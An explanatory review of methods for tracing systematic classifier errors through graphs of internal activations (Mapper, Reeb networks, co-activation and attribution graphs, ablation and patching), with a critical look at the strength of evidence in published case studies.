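# Tracing systematic errors in deep networks with graphs of their internal activity

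## What it means to trace an error inside a network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers used in these steps until the outputs on labelled examples are mostly right. The finished network may do well overall and still make one kind of mistake repeatedly. Because no programmer wrote the faulty rule, it can't be found by reading the code. Researchers have therefore tried recording the network's internal activity, turning the record into a graph, and searching the graph for the layer, neurons or learned features behind the mistake.

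Identifying the part of a network that produces an error is usually called localisation. It is fairly easy to find a part that is active whenever the network errs, but much harder to show that the part causes the error. Even a very thorough search for active parts can end without showing this.

### Layers, units and systematic errors

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It works in layers: each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before, computes a new list and passes it on. In slightly simplified notation, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, write this as

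$$a^{(l)} = \varphi\left(W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $a^{(0)}$ is the photograph as a list of pixel values and $a^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$. The weights $W^{(l)}$ and biases $b^{(l)}$ are numbers learned during training, and $\varphi$ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $a^{(l)}$ is the activation of one unit, or neuron, on this photograph. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. The last layer of the cat-and-dog network has two units, one per answer, and the network outputs the answer with the higher score.

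In convolutional networks, a common design for images, a unit is a filter that slides across the picture and produces a map of numbers. Comparing filters requires first reducing each map to a single value, which Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) do in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by adding up the absolute values. An error can also be traced to a feature, which is a direction or learned component in a layer's activations that responds to something recognisable, such as grass. A feature may involve many units at once. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that a single neuron also often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to say what its activity means.

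Now suppose the network labels some cats as dogs. One wrong answer on a blurred photograph is hardly worth tracing. If most cats photographed on grass come out as dogs, there is something to find. A systematic error is a mistake that a model repeats on inputs sharing some property, and Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, write the condition as

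$$e(S_{y,\mathrm{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\mathrm{attr}})$$

where $e$ is the error rate, $S_{y,\mathrm{attr}}$ is the set of inputs of class $y$ that have the attribute, and $S_{y,\neg\mathrm{attr}}$ is the set of inputs of the same class that lack it. So the comparison is between cats on grass and cats elsewhere. How much larger is "much larger"? That is a choice. In their own experiments Liu and colleagues required a gap of at least 10% in accuracy.

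*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the same thing with an explicit margin, requiring the group's average loss to exceed the whole population's by more than some $\epsilon$. The group must also be as coherent as possible. Without this requirement, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because one could group all the misclassified photographs together and get an error rate of 100%. The search has to use data held back from training, because deep networks usually fit their training examples almost perfectly, leaving few errors to study.

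### Graphs and communities

A graph is a set of nodes, some joined by edges. An edge can have a direction and a weight, which is a number for the strength of the connection. A node's degree is the sum of the weights of its edges. A neural network is a directed graph, with units as nodes and an arrow from each unit to every unit it feeds. But that graph is the same for every photograph, so it cannot by itself show how a cat the network misclassifies differs from one it gets right. The graphs used to trace errors are therefore built from activations, which vary from photograph to photograph.

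Once there is a graph, a common next step is community detection: dividing the nodes into groups with dense connections inside and sparse connections between. The usual score for a division is its modularity. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, define it for weighted graphs pair of nodes by pair of nodes. Added up community by community, their definition becomes

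$$Q = \sum_{c}\left(\frac{w_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right)$$

The sum runs over the communities. For a community $c$, $w_c$ is the total weight of the edges inside it and $d_c$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees, while $m$ is the total weight of all edges in the graph. The first term is the share of all edge weight that lies inside the community. The second is roughly the share expected if the graph were rewired at random with every node's degree unchanged. So $Q$ measures how much more weight lies inside communities than expected by chance. For two triangles joined by one edge, with all weights equal to 1, $Q \approx 0.36$ if each triangle is a community, and $Q$ is exactly 0 if all six nodes form one community.

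Finding the division with the highest $Q$ is computationally intractable for large graphs. Blondel and colleagues proposed an approximation, now known as the Louvain method. Every node starts as its own community. The algorithm takes the nodes in turn and moves each into whichever neighbour's community raises $Q$ most, if any does. When no single move raises $Q$, it collapses each community into one node, adds up the edge weights, and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

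The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. In early tests the order made little difference to the modularity reached, but two divisions with nearly equal modularity can place the same neuron in different groups. This matters to someone who wants to attribute an error to a particular neuron. Maximizing modularity can also merge small groups. On a ring of 30 tight clusters of five nodes each, the division with the highest modularity merges the clusters in pairs, although the method's first pass finds them separately.

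*Robustness of community structure in networks* (2007) notes that ordinary random graphs can be divided in ways that give high modularity, even though most observers would say they have no communities. High modularity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for real community structure. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes the natural remedy, which is to compare the result with random graphs of the same size and expected degrees, but notes that even this produces false positives and false negatives. An algorithm built to find communities of neurons will generally return some, whether or not they do anything in the network.

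### Three graphs of internal activity

The studies of systematic errors build three kinds of graph, which differ in what a node is.

In a Mapper graph, each node is a group of inputs. To build one, an analyst might run a thousand photographs through the classifier, record one layer's activations for each, and group the photographs with similar activations. The groups overlap by design, and an edge joins any two that share photographs. If the misclassified cats are concentrated in one part of the graph, the analyst can look at those photographs and notice the grass. The graph is therefore useful for finding what the errors have in common, and comparing graphs across layers may show where the network starts to represent those cats like dogs. But because the graph contains no units, it can't be used to identify a particular unit behind the error.

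In a co-activation graph, the nodes are units and the edges are correlations between their activations over a dataset. Hod and colleagues built such graphs to look for division of labour inside image classifiers. They weighted each edge by the square of the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. Squaring discards the sign, so positive and negative correlations of equal strength get the same weight. If a community, or group of densely connected units, is active for images of cats on grass, it would be reasonable to suspect it of contributing to errors on those images. But correlation doesn't show the direction of influence, and two units may be correlated only because an earlier unit drives both.

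An attribution graph does have arrows. Its nodes are internal components, either units or features, and each edge estimates how much one component contributed to another, or to the output, on a given input. There are several ways to get such estimates. Cirillo and colleagues describe a cheap one called attribution patching, which approximates the effect of swapping a component's activation on input $x$ for its activation on another input $\tilde{x}$:

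$$\Delta M = \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(x)} \cdot \left(f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\right)$$

$M$ is a measure of the output, such as the dog score minus the cat score, and $f(x)$ is the component's activation. The formula multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the output at the starting point. Two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for every component, whereas actually making the swaps would take a separate run for each one. The formula is only an approximation because it treats the network as linear near $x$. An attribution graph can suggest a route for the photograph being studied, such as from a grass feature through a middle layer to the dog score. The route remains a hypothesis until somebody changes a value along it and checks the effect on the output.

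### Changing a value to see what happens

A deliberate change like this, made while the model runs, is called an intervention. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one recorded on a different input.

Cirillo and colleagues used patching on a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of frequency over time. They ran the network on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and stored its internal values. Then they ran it on the sound of rain, replacing the output of one module in the first block with the stored output. The vacuum-cleaner score rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block also changed the answer. The network had classified both sounds correctly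 before patching, so the experiment shows where information about the sound travels but doesn't explain an error. Tracing the cat mistake would mean inserting an activation from a correctly classified cat into the run on a misclassified one and checking whether the answer changes from "dog" to "cat".

Patching and ablation measure different things. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that in an idealised network whose components add their contributions, patching changes the output in proportion to the difference between a component's values on the two inputs, while ablation changes it in proportion to the component's value on a single input. Suppose a unit outputs 5 on both the misread cat and the correctly read one. Patching it changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes its whole contribution. Neither effect bounds the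 other, and both methods can also give misleading results in other ways.

An intervention also needs a matched control. If an experimenter silences forty neurons and accuracy on cats changes, silencing any other forty might have changed it too. A matched control is a comparison set with the same number of components, in the same layers and with similar activity, that receives the same intervention. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) silences the neurons that a cluster has in one layer, then silences the same number of randomly chosen neurons from that layer, repeats the random choice 100 times, and compares the drops in accuracy. Hod and colleagues did much the same with 19 random sets per cluster. Their clusters were important more often than chance would predict, though not always more important than random sets on average. A cluster in a graph is therefore a reasonable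 place to start looking, but not much more. Both comparisons match size and layer but not activity, so a cluster could still have a larger effect than a random set simply because its neurons are more active.

How much the choice of control matters is clear from a test on language models by Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*. The models received a hint naming a wrong answer, often followed it, and then had to explain their choice. The question was whether the explanation drew on the hint. In the strongest case, intervening on a direction in the activations that encoded the hint had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matching geometry. That looks like success. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Eftekharizadeh's rule is to count only the excess,

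$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention under test and $\Delta(I_0)$ the effect of its matched control.

### Five levels of evidence

Claims that some part of a network is behind an error rest on evidence of very different strength. Five levels cover the ground:

1. Association: the part's activity differs between the errors and the correct answers.
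2. Prediction on new inputs: the part's state forecasts the error on inputs that played no role in selecting it.
3. Effect of intervention: changing the part changes the error.
4. Specificity against matched controls: the change does more to the error than the same change to comparable parts, and it spares correct answers.
5. Lasting repair: a permanent change prevents the error on new data.

The big step is from level 2 to level 3. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the causal theorist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs, from bottom to top, are observation, intervention, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. The paper's running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict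 refusal, then refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. Changing refusal by intervening on the layer shows that the intervention has this effect under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism.

Level 5 matters most to the people who have to use the classifier, but retraining the whole network might fix the error without showing where it arose. A repair is therefore evidence about a particular part of the network only if the change is confined to that part.

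### An invented example: units A, B and C

The following numbers are invented. The classifier labels 1,000 photographs and gets 900 right. All 100 errors are photographs of cats labelled as dogs, and most of the cats are on grass. Units A and B are each active on 90 of the errors and 90 of the correct answers.

Both units appear responsible for the errors. When A is active the network is wrong half the time (90 of 180), and when A is inactive it is wrong about 1.2% of the time (10 of 820). The figures for B are the same. Formal scores don't separate them either. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) adapts formulas that software engineers use to rank suspicious lines of code. The formulas score a neuron from four counts, which record how often it is active or inactive when the network is right or wrong. One of them, Tarantula, takes the share of errors on which the neuron is active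 and divides it by the sum of that share and the share of correct answers on which the neuron is active. For A it gives $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$. Another, Ochiai, gives $90/\sqrt{100 \times 180} \approx 0.67$. B gets the same scores because the formulas use only the counts. DeepFault breaks ties in favour of the neuron nearer the output, so position in the network would decide which unit ranks as more suspicious.

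Eniser and colleagues describe the scores as capturing correlations, yet they also say the high-scoring neurons are responsible for the network's poor performance. Their main evidence is that when they altered correctly classified images to raise the activation of these neurons, the network misclassified the altered images. But altering an image changes many other activations too. The neurons flagged also depend on the formula used. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Tarantula flags a different set of neurons from Ochiai, particularly in convolutional networks.

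More data of the same kind would not separate A from B. Suppose that both respond to grass, but A has a strong connection leading to the dog score and B's is close to zero. B would predict the errors on a fresh batch of photographs as well as A does, which puts it at level 2. If the two are active on exactly the same photographs, a co-activation graph of their on-off states would join them by the strongest possible edge, and community detection would very likely group them together. An attribution graph might tell them apart because it takes the connections into account, but its result would be an estimate.

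Ablation separates them directly. Assume that silencing A or B spoils no correct answers, and add a third unit, C:

| Unit ablated | Old errors removed | New errors created | Errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| C | 75 | 200 | 225 |

If B is in the same layer as A, it serves as a matched control, because it has the same number of units and the same activity. Removing A corrects 70 − 2 = 68 more errors than removing B. A real study would use many controls rather than one, but this result is already substantial progress toward establishing A at level 4. Ten errors occurred while A was inactive, and 20 of the remaining 90 survive its removal, so something besides A also leads to the wrong answer. The result does not fully rule out a role for B. Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed test shows only that a part's role is "not established",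 because the part might act by a route that this intervention did not touch.

Silencing C removes more errors than silencing A. But suppose C raises the dog score on every photograph, whatever the background. Silencing it then shifts the classifier towards "cat", which corrects 75 misread cats but causes errors on 200 real dogs. A classifier that answered "cat" to everything would remove all 100 errors, so the number of errors removed is not enough for a diagnosis. This is why level 4 covers correct answers as well as controls, and why C reaches level 3 but fails level 4.

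A lasting repair would take more than silencing A on these 1,000 photographs. Someone would have to change the network permanently, for instance by setting A's outgoing weights to zero, and then test it on photographs not used to find A.

### Causes in the network and causes in the data

A network presumably has a unit like A because of the data it learned from. Liu and colleagues used chest X-rays to simulate three ways training data can produce a systematic error. First, they trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on data in which medical devices such as tubes appeared mostly in patients without the condition (a correlation of 0.7), so the classifier could learn a spurious link. Second, they made side views rare, at only 2% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart. Third, they flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal views to negative. Because they planted these flaws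 themselves, they knew the origin of each error. They then used their method to look for the errors without access to the classifier's internals.

The cat classifier may have been trained on photographs in which most of the dogs stood on grass, hardly any of the cats did, or someone had labelled outdoor cats carelessly. Any of these problems could explain why training produced unit A, which ties grass to dogs. The claim about unit A is compatible with each of them, because it describes how the trained network gets from grass to the wrong answer.

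But they lead to different repairs. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out that developers who do not know what the failing inputs have in common cannot tell which new examples to collect for retraining. For that purpose they need the finding "cats on grass" and do not need to identify A. Someone who has to fix the existing network without retraining it does need to identify A. However, if the training set stays the same, the next network trained on it may well learn the same mistake in a different unit.

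## Grouping failed inputs by their activations

Grouping a classifier's misclassified photographs by their activations can reveal what the errors have in common. Two photographs that differ in almost every pixel can still produce similar activations, and if the network gives both the same wrong answer, it probably does so for similar reasons. Researchers have done this with Mapper, an algorithm that Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson introduced in 2007 to summarise the shape of a dataset as a graph.

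### How Mapper builds a graph

Mapper takes a set of inputs, each described by a list of activations, and a measure of distance between the lists. It also takes a filter function, or lens, which gives each input a single number. This number could be the probability that the classifier assigns to "cat", or the input's position along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

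The algorithm cuts the filter's range into overlapping intervals. Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, define interval number $s$ as

$$J_s = \left[a + \left(s - 1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right)\Delta,\; a + \left(s + \tfrac{p}{2}\right)\Delta\right], \qquad \Delta = \frac{b - a}{N}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the filter's lowest and highest values, $N$ is the number of intervals and $p$ sets the overlap. Suppose the cat probability runs from 0 to 1, with $N = 5$ and $p = 0.2$. The second interval then runs from 0.18 to 0.42 and the third from 0.38 to 0.62, so a photograph with a cat probability of 0.40 falls into both. With more than one filter, every combination of intervals forms a box. Two filters with five intervals each give 25 boxes.

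Mapper then clusters the photographs in each box separately, by their activations, and makes each cluster a node. For example, photographs with a cat probability near 0.3 might form two nodes, one of cats on grass and another of cats in poor light. An edge joins any two nodes that share a photograph. The intervals have to overlap because otherwise each photograph would belong to only one box, and the graph would have no edges.

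*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the procedure with points scattered around a circle. The filter is each point's distance from the lowest point, with the range of distances split into three intervals that overlap by 30%. The lowest interval contains one arc of the circle, the middle interval contains two separate arcs (left and right), and the highest contains one. Each arc becomes a node, and the points they share connect the four nodes in a ring, so the graph recovers the loop using only distances and one filter.

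Inputs with very different filter values can never share a node, however similar their activations are, so the choice of filter determines in advance which inputs the graph will keep apart.

### About forty failure groups for noisy digits

Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson deliberately used this property by making the classifier's error one of the filters. They trained a small convolutional network on 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It correctly classified 99.05% of 10,000 clean test images. When they flipped a random 25% of the pixels in each test image, accuracy fell to 40.45%, which gave them nearly 6,000 errors to sort.

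They mixed the 20,000 clean and corrupted images and built five graphs, each from a different selection of 16,000 images, keeping the other 4,000 for testing. They described each image by 9,472 activations from the layers between the convolutional part of the network and its output. They left out the ten output values because these contain the digit probabilities directly, but two of their four filters did use probabilities. The filters were the first principal component, the probability of the predicted digit, the probability of the true digit, and the true digit itself.

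A Mapper node is usually too small to be a useful category of failure, so Carlsson and colleagues combined neighbouring nodes by community detection, weighting the edges to favour keeping nodes with similar error levels together. They kept every group that had at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%. Four of the five graphs gave 41 groups and the fifth gave 37. On average, the groups from one graph together held 4,937 of the 16,000 images, and only about ten of those were clean. Roughly 62% of the corrupted images were in a failure group.

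To put the groups to use, they built what they call a correction layer. For each group they trained a simple classifier to tell its members from all other images. If this classifier assigns a new image to the group, the correction layer discards the network's answer and substitutes the group's true digit. For example, a new image that resembles a group of 5s misclassified as 8s gets the answer 5. They tried three kinds of simple classifier:

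| | Held-out images (about half clean) | Newly corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 69.40% | 41.14% |
| With naive Bayes | 73.33% | 48.34% |
| With logistic regression | 75.45% | 59.57% |
| With a linear support vector machine | 75.83% | 60.47% |

The support vector machine did best and hardly touched clean images, which made up only 0.32% of those it assigned to a failure group.

### Where the improvement comes from

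Because of the labels and the test images, the 19-point increase is weaker evidence than it seems that the groups capture something real about the failures.

Because the procedure used the true digit and its probability as filters, it was bound to produce groups with one true digit and a fairly uniform level of error. The consistent failure within each group is therefore not a discovery. Using labels to build the groups is legitimate, since the correction layer doesn't need the true digit of a new image. But the correction layer learned from about 8,000 labelled corrupted images, while the network had trained only on clean ones. Retraining the network's last layer on the same corrupted images might have helped as much, or more. Carlsson and colleagues do not make this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Mapper rather than the extra labelled data.

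The "new" corrupted images were also only partly new. Carlsson and colleagues made them by applying fresh noise to the same 10,000 test digits, and the correction layer had already trained on most of those digits with different pixels flipped.

Their own figures allow a rough check of how much this mattered. In the cross-validation test, 49.7% of the held-out images were clean, and the correction layer left nearly all of those alone. If the whole gain of 6.43 points came from the corrupted images, accuracy on those images rose by

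$$\frac{6.43}{1 - 0.497} \approx 12.8 \text{ points}$$

compared with 19.33 points on the newly corrupted set. Reused handwriting would explain the difference, although Carlsson and colleagues also retrained their classifiers before the last test, which may have contributed. The 12.8 points are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar digits. Even that figure may flatter the method a little, because they chose the classifiers' settings by accuracy in the same cross-validation.

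In *Fibers of Failure*, a later version of the work, Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues (2020) repeated the digit experiment with logistic regression, with similar gains, and added a harder test on a neural network that predicts a steel furnace's electricity use. They built the groups from 9,533 batches of steel and tested the correction on 2,384 later batches. The correction barely helped, reducing the spread of the errors by 121 kilowatt-hours per batch, about the effect of loading 300 kg less scrap, which they considered within the noise of the process. The large gain came on test images that closely resembled the training images, and it nearly disappeared on furnace data from a later period. The later period may not be the whole explanation, because the two cases differ in other ways. For instance, the furnace groups came from 48 process variables instead of activations.

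The digit groups pass a test of prediction on new inputs, at least for this one kind of noise. The correction layer sits on top of a network that still makes the same mistakes, so it is not a repair in the sense of level 5.

### Neurons that go quiet when a 5 becomes an 8

Carlsson and colleagues also tried to get from groups of images to individual neurons. They took three failure groups of 5s, numbered 30, 40 and 47, and compared each with group 50, whose 5s the network classified correctly. All three failure groups leaned towards the answer 8. For each of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer, they computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

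$$D = \sup_x \left|U(x) - V(x)\right|$$

where $U(x)$ is the share of images in one group on which the neuron's activation is at most $x$, and $V(x)$ is the same share in the other group. $D$ is 0 if the neuron behaves identically in both groups and 1 if its values do not overlap at all. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons for each failure group.

They interpreted these neurons with saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a neuron's activation. Neurons 24 and 81, which were on the list for all three groups, seemed to respond to the shape of a 5. Others seemed to respond to a 3 or an 8. For the neurons that seemed to respond to an 8, the important pixels were often noise that closed the open loops of a 5. A blank map means the neuron was inactive. In group 40, neuron 24 had blank maps for 82% of the images and neuron 81 for 92%. In group 30, where the network still gave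 the digit 5 a noticeable probability, the figures were 36% and 61%.

The mistake plausibly happens because noise closes the loops, so the 8 neurons become active, the 5 neurons fall silent, and the answer changes. But this pattern of activity is unsurprising. The network computes its answer from this layer alone, so the layer's activations must differ between an image classified as 5 and one classified as 8. The silence of the 5 neurons may be little more than the wrong answer itself, observed one step before the output.

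The comparison group is also a problem. The failure groups consisted almost entirely of corrupted images, but group 50 probably contained many clean 5s, since about 72% of the images outside the failure groups were clean. Some neurons may therefore have scored highly because they respond to noise, whether or not the noise leads to an error. Corrupted 5s that the network classified correctly would have made a better comparison.

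Nobody changed a neuron's value to see what would happen, so the evidence about these neurons stays at level 1, association. In a network this small, it would have been easy to set neuron 24 to its usual value for a clean 5, check whether the answer moved from 8 back to 5, and repeat the test with other neurons from the same layer.

### Reeb networks: splitting one filter at a time

Mapper becomes awkward when a classifier has many classes. If each of ten class probabilities serves as a filter with ten intervals, there are ten billion boxes, most of which will contain few or no images. Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, found that graphs built this way consisted mostly of tiny disconnected pieces, and proposed a different construction, which they call a Reeb network.

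Their method needs a graph of the inputs themselves, in which each image, for example, has edges to the five images with the most similar activations. It also needs a table $P$ of class probabilities, with one row per input and one column per class. Each column acts as a filter. The first step smooths the table over the graph,

$$P^{(i+1)} = (1-\alpha)P + \alpha D^{-1}A\,P^{(i)}$$

where $A$ records which inputs are neighbours and $D$ how many neighbours each has. With $\alpha = 0.5$, every round mixes an input's original probabilities half and half with the current average of its neighbours. This removes abrupt jumps between similar inputs.

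The algorithm then takes a connected piece of the graph and finds the class whose smoothed probability varies most within it. It cuts that range in half, with a small overlap, and separates each half into its own connected pieces. For example, if the cat probability varies most among a set of photographs, the algorithm divides them into those with higher and lower cat probabilities and puts any in the overlap into both groups. It repeats this on every piece that is still larger than a chosen size. In a demonstration with 1,000 points in three classes, one split gave two pieces, the next round gave seven, and the procedure ended with 247.

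Some of these pieces are too small to be useful, so the algorithm merges each of them with its nearest neighbour. The remaining pieces become the nodes, and an edge joins two nodes that share inputs. Small groups of nodes may still be disconnected from the rest of the graph, so the algorithm adds edges joining them to the closest part of it. The whole procedure took a little over seven hours on about 1.3 million images and 2,000 filters.

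Liu, Dey and Gleich compared AlexNet, an older image classifier, with the more accurate ResNet. They found some groups of screwdriver photographs that both networks classified well and others that only ResNet did. AlexNet mostly succeeded when both the handle and the tip were clearly visible, and mostly failed when only part of the tool was in view or a person was using it. They identified this systematic pattern of errors by looking at the images, but did not test it, for example by cropping the handle out of photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

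### Estimating errors without the answers

A Reeb network can also indicate which predictions are likely to be wrong before anyone has labelled the inputs. The method turns the network back into a graph of individual inputs, marks the training examples with their known labels, and lets these labels spread to neighbouring inputs by the same kind of averaging as before. Each input $i$ ends up with a share $\hat{P}_{ij}$ for each class $j$. If the classifier predicted class $\ell_i$, the estimated error is

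$$e_i = 1 - \hat{P}_{i\ell_i}$$

Suppose the classifier predicts "dog" for a photograph, but 80% of the label weight that reaches the photograph comes from cats and 20% from dogs. The estimated error is then 0.8.

Liu, Dey and Gleich measure the quality of this estimate by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5. On the three-class demonstration, the estimate reached 0.95, while the classifier's own uncertainty (one minus the probability of its prediction) reached 0.87. The gap was larger for a model that predicts whether mutations in the gene BRCA1 are harmful, where the estimate reached 0.90 and the model's uncertainty 0.66. Reversing the predictions that looked wrong raised that model's test accuracy from 78% to 86%. Training accuracy also rose, from 87% to 98%, but this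 means little because the estimate starts from the same training labels.

So the estimate predicts errors on inputs whose labels it has not used. It is unclear how much the Reeb network contributes to this, because the same spreading of labels would work on the original graph of neighbours, without splitting or merging, and the reported AUC comparisons are only with the classifier's own confidence. Liu, Dey and Gleich grant that other methods can give similar estimates, but claim that their map has the advantage of letting a person see why a prediction is doubtful.

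### Errors that turn out to be in the labels

Several of the doubtful regions they found had less to do with the classifier than with the labels.

In a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, the gas pump region of the graph contained seven pictures of cars labeled "cassette player". Liu, Dey and Gleich suspect that they came from advertisements for cars with cassette players. Checking the classifier's mistakes would have missed most of them, because when the researchers retrained its last layer 100 times, it disagreed with the bad label on an average of only 1.3 of the seven images. In 74 of the 100 resulting graphs, all seven images still appeared close together near images of another class, and in another 22 graphs six of them did. None of 10,000 random draws of seven images met the same criteria. The group is therefore stable, although the criteria describe a pattern that the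 researchers had already seen.

The Amazon product data had a different problem, ambiguous labels. A classifier often confused "Routers" with "Networking Products", which overlap because a router is a networking product. It had similar trouble with "Data Storage" and "Computer Components", since an internal hard drive is both. A second classifier with a different design had the same difficulties, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one network's weights, though both classifiers learned from the same products and reviews.

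The best check used chest X-rays. A program had labelled the images by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases, so many of the labels are likely to be wrong. Experienced radiologists also labelled 810 test images, and they disagreed with the original label of normal or abnormal in 222 cases. Liu, Dey and Gleich flagged an image whenever its estimated error was far from the error recorded with the original label. Of the 265 images they flagged, 138 were mislabelled according to the radiologists, compared with about 73 expected if 265 images were picked at random. Their method's AUC for finding wrong labels was 0.75, against 0.60 for a method based on the classifier's confidence.

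Their evidence for the BRCA1 model is less convincing. They looked at 771 nodes containing error estimates that were badly off, and found that 662 of them, or 86% (the paper prints 81%), included at least one mutation whose laboratory results were insignificant or conflicting. But a node can contain dozens of mutations, and we can't tell whether 86% is high without the same figure for all the other nodes.

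Checking the label of a test image can show whether the error recorded for that image came from the network or the label. An error is recorded when the network's answer disagrees with the label, so if a radiologist finds that the label is wrong and the network is right, the mistake was in the label. Intervening on the network could not have shown this. Checking labels can also reveal mistakes that were never counted because the network agreed with a wrong label.

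It is much weaker evidence about how the network learned. To show that wrong or ambiguous *training* labels cause bad predictions, someone would have to correct those labels, retrain the network and see whether its errors disappear. A good control would be to retrain it after correcting the same number of labels in unrelated regions. Liu, Dey and Gleich did not retrain a network on corrected labels in any of these cases.

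### Caged cougars and branching graphs

A convincing group of failed inputs can easily suggest a cause that has not been tested. In an early study of the VGG16 image classifier, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis*, Goldfarb (2018) ran 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs through the network, recorded more than 100,000 activations for each, and built a Mapper graph. The misclassified images fell in one dense area. They included caged cougars and panthers that the network had labelled as chimpanzees and other apes, but the study did not test whether the cages caused these errors.

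Goldfarb hypothesized that the training set contained many chimpanzees in zoos, so the network had come to associate cages with apes. A heat map for one caged cougar showed the strongest activations on the cage, and he took such maps as proof that the network had focused on objects other than the cats. The maps show that the network responded strongly to the cage, but not that the cage caused it to answer "chimpanzee". One could test this by editing the bars out of the photograph. Goldfarb also did not count the caged chimpanzees in the training set.

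He had also hoped for more than one cluster of errors, because the single cluster mixed failures that probably had different causes. He got four clusters, including one for glare and one for cluttered backgrounds, only when he replaced the activations with pixel data from a different set of images. In that experiment he also gave every image a feature marking whether its label was one the network often got wrong. If the distance measure included that feature, it would have helped group the failures.

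Rathore and colleagues, whose circle example appears above, focused more on the graph's shape than on its clusters. Their filter is the overall size of an activation vector, and they look for nodes where the graph branches. In the last layer of a network trained on small images from ten classes, they found a node that contained both horses and deer. One branch from it held only deer, and the other held horses. They suggest that such branching points show where a network begins to separate two classes, and that a developer might respond to confusion between the classes by adding suitable training images or changing the layer.

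A node with both horses and deer need not contain any misclassified images, and Rathore and colleagues do not report how many it has. Their choice of filter may also make branches more likely. Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, used the same filter on the same collection of images. They found a central region of mixed classes with small activation vectors, from which single-class branches extended towards larger ones. A branching point could therefore mean only that small activation vectors resemble one another whatever the class. Connecting it with errors would require showing that images near the branching point are misclassified more often than images of the same classes further along the branches.

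### How much depends on the settings

Mapper users have to choose the filters, the number of intervals, the overlap, the distance measure and the clustering method, and each choice can change the graph even when the data stay the same. In the circle example, using one interval instead of three puts all the points in a single cluster, and the loop vanishes. With no overlap, the ring becomes four unconnected nodes. If the clustering method tolerates larger gaps, the left and right arcs merge and the ring turns into a chain.

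Such effects could well be present in the published examples. Rathore and colleagues found the horse and deer branches with 40 intervals and an overlap of 20%, but their graph for frogs and cats, from the same layer of the same network, uses 100 intervals and an overlap of 40%. They show each pair of classes at only one setting, so it is unclear whether the horse and deer branches would still appear at the setting used for frogs and cats. They did independently check another example, a split between images of legs and faces, and found that its points also stood apart from about 86,000 neighbouring points in an ordinary two-dimensional projection. This makes it less likely that the split is an artefact of Mapper, but it does not show how many other splits would have appeared at a different setting.

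Purvine and colleagues tuned the number of intervals and the overlap by hand, then kept these settings fixed while adding noise to the images. Small amounts of noise changed the graph little, but this experiment did not test how much the graph depends on the settings.

The roughly forty failure groups in the digit experiment are hard to reproduce, because Carlsson and colleagues list the filters and the distance measure but not the number of intervals or the overlap, and they used commercial software with a patented grouping method. All five graphs had nearly the same number of groups, but any two graphs shared three quarters of their images, and similar counts do not guarantee that the groups were the same.

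Of the Reeb network method's eight parameters, the two that matter most are the size at which splitting stops and the overlap. On the Amazon data, Liu, Dey and Gleich varied each while holding the other fixed. The confusion between routers and networking products stayed visible with a stopping size of 100 or 200 products, and with overlaps from 0.5% to 1.5%. Larger values of either parameter mixed different classes together. This check is useful and better than most Mapper studies offer, but it covers a fairly narrow range, and the overlap they chose for their datasets varied from 0.5% to 10%. They recommend starting with large values and reducing them until the classes are no longer clearly mixed. Someone who follows that advice cannot cite the separation of classes in the graph as evidence that the network separates them.

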